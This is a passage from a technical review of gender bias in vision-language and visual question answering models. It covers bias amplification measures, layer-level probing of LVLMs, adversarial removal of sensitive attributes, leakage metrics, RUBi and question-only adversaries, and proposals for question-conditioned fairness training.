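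Suppose the probability of "beer" is 0.2 for "person", 0.3 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman". The scores are ln 1.5 = 0.41 for men and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for women, so the bias is −1.10.

Srinivasan and Bisk tested six objects, with six images of men and six of women for each. Both the text and the images linked purses and aprons to women, and briefcases and beer to men. The differences for suits and wine were small. In some cases the stereotype overrode the image, so the model failed to favour a plainly visible object.

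They measured the two effects separately, so the claim that biases "compound" rests mainly on both pointing in the same direction. If the two biases act independently, the log scores add and the effects on the probability multiply. For example, if a word and an image each doubled the odds of "purse" relative to "briefcase", together they would quadruple those odds.

Training on image-text pairs shifted most of the associations towards men. "Purse", for example, became more associated with men and less with women than in BERT. A text-only check of 40 stereotyped objects found the same overall shift, although most objects were still associated with their stereotypical gender. The check is useful because the main experiment used only 12 images per object.

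Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the source of such effects inside LVLMs. They asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", swapped the gender word, and replaced one layer's activations (its internal values) with a blend of its activations from the two versions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one dataset, and layers of the image encoder for about 35%.

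This doesn't show that bias from images arises in the language layers, because only the wording changed. The 35% is also hard to explain, because LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question. Its activations should be identical for both versions, so blending them should have no effect.

### Gender associations inside LVLMs

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied images that give no clear evidence of gender. They used an image generator to create 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender. They tested four open LVLMs with seven or eight billion parameters.

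When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually choosing "male". The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the person was male or female. The table shows how often they guessed "male" for some of the occupations.

| Occupation | US workers who are women | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
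|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Occupational stereotypes alone do not explain the models' guesses. The models guessed "male" for most hairdressers and babysitters, and they did not guess "female" for most people in any mostly male occupation. The pictures also seem to matter, because the Qwen models guessed "female" for about 40% of the pilots but only 12% of the hairdressers, which neither stereotypes nor a simple male default would explain.

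#### What the researchers measured

An LVLM represents an image as a series of visual tokens, which are vectors that correspond to small patches of the picture and change from layer to layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues projected each token into the space of the model's word vectors and found the 20 closest words in a list of 21 male and 21 female terms, such as "father" and "actress". The token's score is the balance of male and female terms among those 20, from −1 if all are male to +1 if all are female. The image's score is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest gender associations.

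Several checks suggest that the score measures gender. It was near zero for scenes without people, and shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. It also correlated moderately (r = 0.52) with the output of a separate classifier trained on people whose gender was visible.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female throughout, though less strongly near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, sometimes becoming male, and the models guessed "male" for most of these images. No occupation had a male-leaning score in the middle layers and mostly "female" guesses.

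Clothing colour also changed the score. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers. The late fall in female associations also appeared, but more mildly, in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning probably strengthened the pattern but did not create it.

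#### How strong the causal evidence is

These layer scores are correlations, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. They removed an attribute direction, along which gender varies in the model's vector space, from Qwen2-VL's visual tokens at layer 16. "Female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. Each occupation had only 20 images, so these drops represent seven, four and two images.

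They then did the reverse in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, adding a direction calculated from images of visibly female people. They used 30 images for each of three occupations. "Female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that gender information in the middle layers affects the answer, at least in two models. It is not evidence for the claim in the paper's title that later layers suppress female associations, because adding the features of a visibly female person should make a model more likely to answer "female" whether or not any suppression occurs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the components responsible for the late fall. They also did not test how much the layer scores depend on their method of projecting visual tokens into word space.

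### Which older findings recur in current LVLMs

The tendency to infer gender from context has persisted. The 2017 classifier labelled too many people near keyboards as men, and the newer models guess "male" for most hairdressers whose gender isn't visible. The second case is not strictly bias amplification, because there is no correct gender to compare the guess with. These guesses also appear mainly when the user insists on one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the models largely identify gender correctly when it is clearly visible.

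The shift towards men that Srinivasan and Bisk found may also have a parallel in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study of Qwen2-VL. When they gave the model only the name of a mostly female occupation, its female association grew stronger in the later layers, but with an image it grew weaker. The two studies measure different things, but in both, adding visual information or training seems to favour male associations.

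Gendered context still affects models when their output specifies gender. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had LVLMs choose between "his" and "her" for people at work. Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. Examples of only one gender also shifted captions, but less, and had no such effect on VQA.

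In VQA, the accuracy gap between images of men and images of women varied by model. When gendered words in the questions were replaced with neutral ones and the models were given no examples, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 6.4 percentage points higher on images of men. Qwen3-VL's was 1.6 points higher on images of men, and MiniCPM's was 0.3 points higher on images of women. With 1,056 images of each gender, the standard error of each gap could be as large as about 2 points, so only the Phi-3.5-vision gap is clearly more than noise.

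Bias amplification is harder to compare across generated texts because the standard measures assume a fixed list of labels. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner argue that these measures don't account for the meaning of generated captions, and propose a directional measure for captions. Free-text answers to visual questions pose the same difficulty.

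## Adversarial training that removes a sensitive attribute

If a question doesn't mention gender, a model can treat men and women differently only if its internal vectors for their images differ. Adversarial training tries to remove that difference. It trains an encoder to produce vectors that are useful for the task but don't let a second network, the adversary, predict the sensitive attribute.

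Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed the method so that a classifier trained on labelled data of one kind, such as film reviews, would also work on unlabelled data of another, such as book reviews. They trained the features so that an adversary could not distinguish the two kinds of review. Fairness researchers adapted the method by having the adversary predict gender or race instead. Later work applied the approach to VQA, both with an adversary that receives only the question and in a system called Fair-VQA, and to CLIP, with adversarially trained prompts.

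### The objective and one training step

A task predictor uses the encoder's vector to choose an answer, and the adversary uses it to guess the attribute. Each has a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Training then has two competing goals:

Encoder and task predictor: minimise L_task − λ × L_adv

Adversary: minimise L_adv

The weight λ sets how much task performance the encoder can lose in order to hide the attribute. Suppose the image shows a female doctor. The predictor gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6, a loss of 0.51, and the adversary gives "woman" 0.8, a loss of 0.22. With λ = 1, the encoder's objective, which training minimises, is 0.51 − 0.22 = 0.29. If a change to the encoder lowers both probabilities to 0.5, both losses become 0.69 and the objective falls to 0, so the change counts as an improvement even though the answer got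 worse. With λ = 0.1, the same change raises the objective from 0.49 to 0.62 and counts as a step in the wrong direction.

When the data has equal numbers of men and women, the encoder does best if the adversary guesses gender correctly half the time. If the adversary were wrong more often, it could improve by reversing its guesses.

A training step can alternate between the two goals:

1. The encoder converts a batch of images into vectors. With the encoder fixed, the adversary's parameters change to lower L_adv.
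2. With the adversary fixed, the parameters of the encoder and the task predictor change to lower L_task − λ × L_adv.

Ganin and colleagues do both at once with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward, it passes the vector on unchanged. On the way back, the training algorithm computes gradients, which show how the loss would change with each parameter, and the layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. In a common version that also multiplies the gradient by λ, the updates with learning rate μ are

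encoder ← encoder − μ × (gradient of L_task − λ × gradient of L_adv)

task predictor ← task predictor − μ × gradient of L_task

adversary ← adversary − μ × gradient of L_adv

Without the minus sign in the first line, the encoder would learn to make the attribute easier to predict. The technique is still in use. For example, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a gender adversary to train a model that outlines regions of an image.

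### An adversary that reads the answer

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives the adversary the model's output instead of its internal vector. The kind of fairness then depends on whether the adversary receives anything else. If it receives only the output, training pushes the model towards independence. If it also receives the correct answer, the output helps it only by revealing more about gender than that answer does, so training pushes the model towards equality of odds.

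They also changed the update. With W for the model's parameters, the model moves against

∇L_task − proj(∇L_task) − α × ∇L_adv

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to W, and proj(∇L_task) is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting this part stops an improvement on the task from also helping the adversary. The last term actively raises the adversary's loss, with a weight α.

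On US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, the equality-of-odds version lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The rate of wrongly predicting a high income rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The rate of missing a high income fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Both gaps almost closed, but mostly because the error rate rose for the group that had the lower one.

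Zhang and colleagues describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their models tended to come closer to independence than to equality of odds until the researchers increased α during training.

### Measuring leakage

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) ran the main early test on photographs of people. They measured leakage by training a separate classifier, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender from labels alone. In COCO, for example, images with plates show more women than men, so the label "plate" gives the attacker a clue. They trained and tested attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%.

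Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it receives the correct labels, and model leakage is its accuracy when it receives a model's outputs. Comparing the two directly would be misleading because a model makes mistakes, and random mistakes hide gender. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. Amplification is then

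amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same F1

They tested object recognition on COCO and activity recognition on imSitu, a dataset that labels each image with one verb, such as "cooking". They used only images of people, with 22,826 training images from COCO and 24,301 from imSitu. They took gender from the captions or from annotations of who was performing the action. The model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

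On COCO, the attacker predicted gender correctly for 67.72% of images from the true labels and for 60.53% after those labels were made as inaccurate as the model's predictions. It was correct for 70.46% when it used the model's outputs. The amplification was therefore 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points on COCO and 76.93 − 56.46 = 20.47 points on imSitu, although neither model's task was to predict gender.

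#### Balanced data did not help

The researchers then removed images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women. This left 3,078 training images of each gender in COCO and 7,342 in imSitu. Dataset leakage fell to 53.15% and 53.99%, almost chance, but amplification rose slightly, to 10.37 and 21.63 points.

As in the earlier hairnet example, their explanation is that unlabelled features can't be balanced. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, which leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

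The attackers received yes-or-no labels from the datasets but raw scores from the models, which probably inflates the amplification figures. A raw score can show that a handbag is slightly more likely in one picture than in another, which gives the attacker extra information even if the model's final answers are the same. This affects the absolute figures more than comparisons between models. *DPA* (2024) notes that leakage can detect amplification in balanced data but cannot show which way the bias runs.

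#### Before and after adversarial training

Wang and colleagues first trained the classifier normally, then trained the adversary to recognise gender, and finally added the adversarial loss. They compared adversaries at three places in the network, and the one at the last convolutional layer, near the output, worked best. The table compares it with several alternatives.

| Data and method | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at same F1 | Amplification | F1 |
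|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, people blacked out along their outlines | 65.72 | 59.76 | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| COCO, adversary | 64.92 | 60.35 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| COCO, balanced data | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| COCO, balanced data and adversary | 54.91 | 52.40 | 2.51 | 38.98 |
| imSitu, original | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, adversary | 62.65 | 56.02 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
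| imSitu, balanced data | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| imSitu, balanced data and adversary | 57.49 | 52.85 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

The adversary cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.21 points on COCO and 2.26 on imSitu. The paper at one point describes these as cuts in model leakage, but model leakage fell much less. On COCO it went from 20.46 points above chance to 14.92, a cut of 27%.

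Blacking out the people was less effective and reduced accuracy more, partly because it can also hide objects they are holding. The remaining leakage shows how much information about gender comes from the surroundings or the person's outline.

The 2017 study that found the keyboard bias also proposed a correction, which adjusts a model's predictions to match the gender ratios in the training data. On a COCO model that predicted both objects and gender, this correction left amplification about the same (12.85 points before and 13.15 after), while an adversary reduced it to 4.81.

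These are good results for object and activity labels, but they don't show that gender information was removed from the network's internal features, because the attackers were given only its outputs.

### Recovering the attribute afterwards

An adversary that performs at chance may be a poor test of whether a sensitive attribute has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text encoders on tweets with a gradient reversal layer. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. The attributes were the tweeter's gender, age and race, with dialect used as a proxy for race. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%.

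In the sentiment task, adversarial training did not fully remove information about race from the encoder's output. The adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, but the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen. The other tasks gave similar results.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarially trained encoder |
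|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points above chance. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. The encoder can make the adversary's current predictions fail without removing the information, and a new classifier can still learn to extract it because the encoder is frozen while that classifier trains.

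Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the main task would not train. Raising λ to 5 also prevented the sentiment task from training, leaving its accuracy at 50%. Elazar and Goldberg recommend always checking the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

Attribute information has also remained after adversarial training in image recognition and in newer work. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained an adversary to remove the difference between colour and greyscale pictures, but a new classifier could still tell them apart 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered a considerable amount of attribute information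 after gradient reversal.

### What removal costs

Wang, Qinami and colleagues also found that adversarial training could lower accuracy even where fairness and accuracy did not conflict. They altered a set of small photographs so that five object classes were 95% colour and five were 95% greyscale, then tested on balanced data. An ordinary classifier scored 88.5%, and the better of two adversarial versions scored 84.1%. A model with a shared encoder and separate output layers for colour and greyscale scored 92.0% when the researchers added the two layers' scores together.

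On photographs of celebrities, where attributes such as smiling correlate with gender, an ordinary model scored 74.7 on a gender-balanced precision measure. The adversarial version scored 71.9, and its bias amplification by the 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019. The model with separate output layers scored 76.3. Showing rare combinations of attribute and gender more often during training scored highest, at 77.6. The two studies balanced their data differently and measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that balanced data doesn't help. Repeating rare images keeps the whole dataset, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues discarded most of their COCO images.

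One explanation for the lost accuracy is that the sensitive attribute overlaps with useful features. The researchers give the example of a loan applicant who works as a nurse. The job suggests that the applicant is a woman, but it also matters to the loan decision, so an encoder that hides gender completely must discard some information about the job.

Adversarial training also needs an attribute label for every image used to train the adversary, though not for images the model processes after training. These labels are usually someone's guess from a photograph or caption, and both image studies used two gender labels. Small groups are a particular problem because an adversary would have few examples to learn from. COCO, for example, has very few images of darker-skinned women.

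### A lower bound on the error

Some of the cost is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a model's predictions are independent of group membership, then

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1|

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the correct answer is, for example, "doctor". Suppose the base rates of two groups are p₀ and p₁, and the model answers "doctor" for a share q of each group. In group 0, the share of wrong answers must be at least |q − p₀|, because any surplus or shortage of "doctor" answers must come from mistakes. In group 1, it must be at least |q − p₁|. These two bounds add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|, so the two error rates do too.

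In the earlier test set, where 80% of the men and 20% of the women were doctors, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At least one group then has an error rate of 30% or more, whatever the value of q. If the model answers "doctor" for half of each group, at least 30% of its answers are wrong for men and at least 30% for women. If it answers "doctor" for 80% of each group, it can be right about every man, but it must be wrong about at least 60% of the women.

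The theorem holds for any model and training method, but it has several conditions:

- There are two possible answers and two groups. A VQA model has many answers, but the bound still applies to each one separately, as "doctor" or "not doctor".
- Independence is exact. If the model has an answer disparity, the bound falls by that amount, so a disparity of 0.2 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4.
- Both groups count equally, whatever their size. If 90% of the people are men, a model that is right about every man and wrong about 60% of the women has an overall error of only 6%.
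- An error means disagreement with the label. If annotators answered "shopping" because of a stereotype, some of these "errors" would be improvements.

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and independence need not cost anything.

Zhao and Gordon also trained models on census data with increasing weight on the adversary. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. With a weight of 5, the disparity in predictions fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the disparity by another 0.4 points but raised the error to 20.1%. The accuracy gap between men and women hardly changed, from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one.

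Strict independence can also create new differences between groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested several ways of removing group information on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and none removed it completely. In a version of a Dutch dataset with very different base rates, near-independence reduced the disparity in predictions from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates, measured by equality of odds, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The researchers suspect that earlier methods improved fairness partly because they failed to remove all the group information.

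Removing only the group differences among people with the same correct label gave better results. On the Dutch data, this reduced the gap in error rates to 0.03 with almost no loss of predictive performance. In the doctor example, it would mean hiding gender among doctors and among nurses, while still letting the model answer "doctor" more often for men if more of the men are doctors. A model trained this way can be perfectly accurate, but the method depends on correct labels and leaves in place any difference between the groups that the labels contain.

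## Adversarial and attribute-aware training for visual question answering

VQA researchers began training models against an adversary in 2018, to weaken language priors rather than social bias. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) added a second network that predicts the answer from the question's vector alone, without the image. If this network succeeds, the main model can also guess the answer with little use of the image. The method therefore trains the question encoder to make the second network fail.

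### A question-only adversary

A fairness adversary predicts gender or race, but this one predicts the answer. It is a small two-layer network, and the two sides have opposing goals:

VQA model: minimise L_VQA − λ × L_Q

Adversary: minimise L_Q

L_VQA is the loss when the model uses both the image and the question, and L_Q is the adversary's loss when it uses only the question. The adversary's reversed gradient changes only the question encoder.

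Some language priors are useful, however. The words "What color" should lead a model to expect a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a large λ removed even this basic information, which made the adversary fail but also reduced the model's accuracy. An adversary for gender could do similar damage by removing information that some questions need.

They therefore added a second term, which rewards the model for becoming more certain once it has the image. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

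gain = entropy of the question-only answer − entropy of the answer with the image

Suppose the question is "What color is the sky?" and the adversary gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, a distribution which has an entropy of 0.61. With the image, the model gives "blue" 0.95 and "grey" 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 0.20, a gain of 0.41. The full objective subtracts this gain, multiplied by its own weight, from the loss. This term also updates only the question encoder, because the rest of the model could otherwise increase the gain by being overconfident about every answer.

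### RUBi changes the weight of each example

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) also uses a question-only network. It uses the network's predictions to reduce the influence of examples that the model could answer without the image, rather than training the question encoder adversarially against the network.

During training, the question-only network produces a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. RUBi multiplies the VQA model's scores by this mask before calculating the main loss:

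masked score = VQA score × mask

total loss = loss from the masked scores + loss of the question-only network

The second loss trains the question-only network to capture the language prior, without changing the question encoder. After training, the researchers discard this network and use the VQA model's original scores.

The paper's example is the question "What color is the banana?" For a yellow banana, the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8, a loss of 0.22. The mask favours "yellow", which raises the probability to 0.94 and cuts the loss to 0.06, so the model learns little from this example. For a green banana, the same mask lowers the probability of "green" from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more from it.

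### Results on VQA-CP

Both teams tested their methods on VQA-CP ("Changing Priors"), the re-split data in which the usual answers differ between training and test. VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions from VQA v2.0. The table compares SAN, an older attention model, with UpDn, which uses features from detected objects.

| Model and training | VQA-CP v2, all questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
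|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ordinary | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| SAN, adversary | 27.24 | 54.50 | 14.91 | 16.33 |
| SAN, adversary and entropy term | 33.29 | 56.65 | 15.22 | 26.02 |
| SAN, RUBi | 37.63 | 59.49 | 13.71 | 32.74 |
| UpDn, ordinary | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| UpDn, adversary | 40.08 | 42.34 | 13.02 | 46.33 |
| UpDn, adversary and entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
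| UpDn, RUBi | 44.23 | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 |

RUBi did best with both models. Cadene and colleagues also designed their own model, whose accuracy rose from 38.46% to 47.11% with RUBi, averaged over five training runs. Both methods reduced accuracy modestly on ordinary data. On the VQA v2.0 validation set, RUBi lowered that model's accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%, and the adversary with the entropy term lowered UpDn's from 63.48% to 62.75%.

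For UpDn, the adversary with the entropy term raised accuracy on yes/no questions by 23 points but lowered it by almost 11 points on "other" questions, the category that includes "What is this person's job?" The ordinary model scored only 42% on yes/no questions, while random guessing would score close to 50%. Much of the gain could therefore come from dropping an answering pattern that lowers scores on this test set, rather than from using the image better.

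One of the RUBi examples shows how this could happen. Most training answers to "Is this person skiing?" are "yes", and most test answers are "no". The ordinary model almost always answered "yes", while the RUBi model answered "no" 80% of the time. A model that had only learned to prefer the rarer training answer would also do well here. Cadene and colleagues show images where their model seems to attend to the right region, but a few examples don't show how often it does.

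Some of the measured gains may also be slightly overstated. VQA-CP has no validation set, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported the best-performing weights from a small search, so they presumably used test results to choose them.

They also checked whether the question encoder had lost information. On the training data, the question-only network's accuracy was 24.84% with an ordinary SAN encoder and 13.85% with theirs. The second figure seems to be the adversary's accuracy at the end of training. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder might recover more information, as the earlier experiments on tweets showed.

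### Later work on language priors

Researchers have continued to pursue the same aim. Counterfactual VQA, a successor to RUBi, estimates how much of each answer's score comes from the question alone and subtracts that part:

corrected score = score with question and image − score with question and a placeholder image

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, report 53.55% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 for this method and 60.23% for their own model, IOG-VQA. IOG-VQA also uses adversarial training, but with a generator that creates artificial features and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. This part added only 0.36 points on its own. Adding it together with distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of other models, raised accuracy from 56.41% to 60.23%.

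The same study suggests that how well these methods work depends heavily on the model they are combined with. When Li and colleagues used RUBi's loss with their own architecture, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was 30.77%, well below the 39.94% they list for an ordinary UpDn. Their main results break accuracy down by answer type, not by the people in the images.

### Why success on VQA-CP does not show fairness

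VQA-CP doesn't compare groups of people, so a method could raise the overall score while widening the accuracy gap between men and women. Neither Ramakrishnan and colleagues nor Cadene and colleagues report accuracy by gender. Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined the question "What color is the dress she/he is wearing?", but they used it to show that the ordinary model answered "blue" too often.

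The methods also do not address an important source of social bias, the image. In the earlier example of doctors and nurses, the question was the same for everyone, so it contained no gender information for the adversary to remove, and RUBi's mask was identical for a male doctor and a female doctor. A model with no language prior could still have the 60-point answer disparity.

These methods may help more when the question contains a gendered word. A question-only network can learn from the words "man" and "woman" that "skateboarding" is a more common answer for men. RUBi would then give less weight to examples of male skateboarders and more to examples of female ones, which should weaken the stereotype. This prediction is reasonable, but results on VQA-CP can't confirm it.

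Reducing a model's reliance on the question could also make it rely more on stereotypes about a person's appearance. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, argue that methods which reduce bias from either the text or the image usually increase bias from the other. The evidence they cite for this includes work on image classifiers with several misleading visual cues, so it applies only indirectly to gender or race in VQA.

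### Fair-VQA predicts the attribute

Park, Hwang and colleagues addressed social bias directly in *Fair-VQA* (2020). They argued that earlier work had improved VQA accuracy without considering whether the answers were fair with respect to sensitive attributes such as gender. According to the paper's full title, their system works "through sensitive attribute prediction".

Parraga and colleagues classify Fair-VQA as a "fair module", a component added to an existing model, rather than as an adversarial method. They list it among systems that predict a sensitive attribute and use the prediction to adjust the answer, which is close to the opposite of adversarial removal.

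A hypothetical module shows how such an adjustment could work, though Fair-VQA's module may work differently. Suppose a photograph shows a woman, and the VQA model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.35 and "nurse" 0.65. In the training data, 20% of the women were doctors and 80% were nurses. The module predicts "woman" and divides each probability by that occupation's share among women. The results are 0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75 for "doctor" and 0.65 / 0.8 = 0.81 for "nurse". Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "doctor" a probability of 0.68.

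The correction depends on the predicted gender. If 80% of the men in the training data were doctors and the module mistook the woman for a man, it would divide by 0.8 and 0.2 instead. This would raise "nurse" from 0.65 to 0.88 and strengthen the stereotype. The module would also overcorrect if the skew in the training data were accurate and the model had good visual evidence for "nurse".

This approach keeps the original features available, so the model can still answer questions about gender. Parraga and colleagues note that researchers can also freeze the original model so that it doesn't lose what it has learned. But they warn that a separate module may work less well than changing the model's own parameters.

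### What changes when an adversary moves to VQA

A VQA model receives a new task with every question, so researchers can't decide once whether gender should affect the output, as they can for an image classifier with a single task. The question-only adversary did not predict a sensitive attribute, so its results are weak evidence of how a gender adversary would behave in VQA. The arguments that follow are therefore based on how the task works, not on experiments.

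#### Questions that ask for the attribute

Suppose adversarial training succeeds completely, and nothing the answer decoder receives contains information about the person's gender. Let h be everything the decoder receives, and let p be the share of women in the data. Then

P(woman | h) = p, for every h

For "Is this a man or a woman?", the decoder can do no better than always giving the more common answer, so its accuracy is at most that answer's frequency. With equal numbers of men and women, this is 50%.

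With two men for every woman, roughly the ratio in COCO, a model that always answers "man" scores 67%. It is right about every man and wrong about every woman, so perfectly removing gender has produced the largest possible accuracy gap on this question, 100 points. The lower bound on the error gives the same result, because the base rate of the answer "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women, so the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 1.

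#### Questions that use gender to identify someone

A model may need to recognise gender even to answer a question that isn't about gender, such as "What is the woman holding?" Suppose a photograph shows a man with a racket and a woman with an umbrella. Without information about gender, a model that recognises both objects perfectly still has to guess which one the woman is holding. If she is equally likely to be holding either object in such pictures, the model's accuracy is 50%.

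Replacing "woman" with "person" would remove the gendered word, but the question would no longer have a clear answer unless the image shows only one person or the question identifies the person in another way, as in "the person on the left".

Labeling is also harder when a photograph shows several people. A single label such as "man" doesn't describe a picture of a mixed group, so the adversary needs to predict the gender of the person the question is about. That requires a label for each person and a way to match each question to the right person.

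#### Missing labels

The easiest way to get gender labels in VQA is from the wording of the questions, but this works for only about one in seven questions in VQA v2.0.

Questions that contain gendered words are also the wrong ones to train on. If the adversary receives a vector that combines the question and the image, it can predict gender from the word "woman" and ignore the picture. The model would then learn to hide the word but learn much less about hiding visual evidence of gender. That evidence matters for questions such as "What is this person's job?", which would have no gender label.

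Captions can supply more labels, as they did in the earlier experiments on object recognition. Researchers could also pay people to label each person in the images. When no label is available, they can leave out the adversary's loss and train on the answer as usual.

### Conditioning the adversary on the question

A model could keep information about gender and use it only when the question calls for it. The simplest way to train this is to switch the adversary on and off:

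minimise L_task − λ × m(Q) × L_adv

Here m(Q) is 1 if the answer to question Q should not depend on gender, and 0 if it should. For "Is this a man or a woman?", m(Q) is 0, so training doesn't penalise the model for using gender.

In many VQA models, the image encoder produces the same vectors whatever the question is. If the adversary removes gender information from these vectors because of a question about jobs, that information is also missing when someone asks about gender. The adversary must therefore come after the fusion step, where the vector can differ from question to question. The image encoder can then retain gender information, while the fusion step learns when to pass it on.

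| Question | How gender matters | Effect of removing gender everywhere | What the adversary should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is this person's job?" | It should not affect the answer | May reduce stereotyped answers | Hide gender after fusion |
| "Is this a man or a woman?" | It is the answer | Accuracy falls to chance | Switch off |
| "What is the woman holding?", with a man also present | It identifies the person | The model may describe the wrong person | Let the model find the person, then hide gender |
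| "What color is the bus?" | It is irrelevant | Little or none | Hide gender if there is a label |

The third row is the hardest case because a single switch can't allow gender in one step and forbid it in the next. A system could first select the right person, then pass on only the vector for that person's region and apply the adversary to it.

Someone must also set m(Q) for hundreds of thousands of questions. Rules could handle the obvious cases, but a question such as "What is she wearing?" is harder to classify.

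#### Giving the adversary the question and the correct answer

Researchers could give the adversary the question as an extra input instead of using a switch. The adversary would then measure how much the combined vector reveals about gender beyond what the wording reveals. But for "What is the woman doing?", the adversary predicts gender perfectly from the word "woman", whatever the vector contains, so it gives the model no training signal to avoid stereotypes about women. Replacing the word with "person" during training would restore that signal, at least for images of one person.

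Researchers could also give the adversary the correct answer, as in adversarial training for equality of odds. This would handle questions about gender without a switch. The correct answer to "Is this a man or a woman?" already reveals the person's gender, so the adversary would not push the model to hide it. The adversary would still push the model to treat male and female doctors alike when the question is "What is this person's job?"

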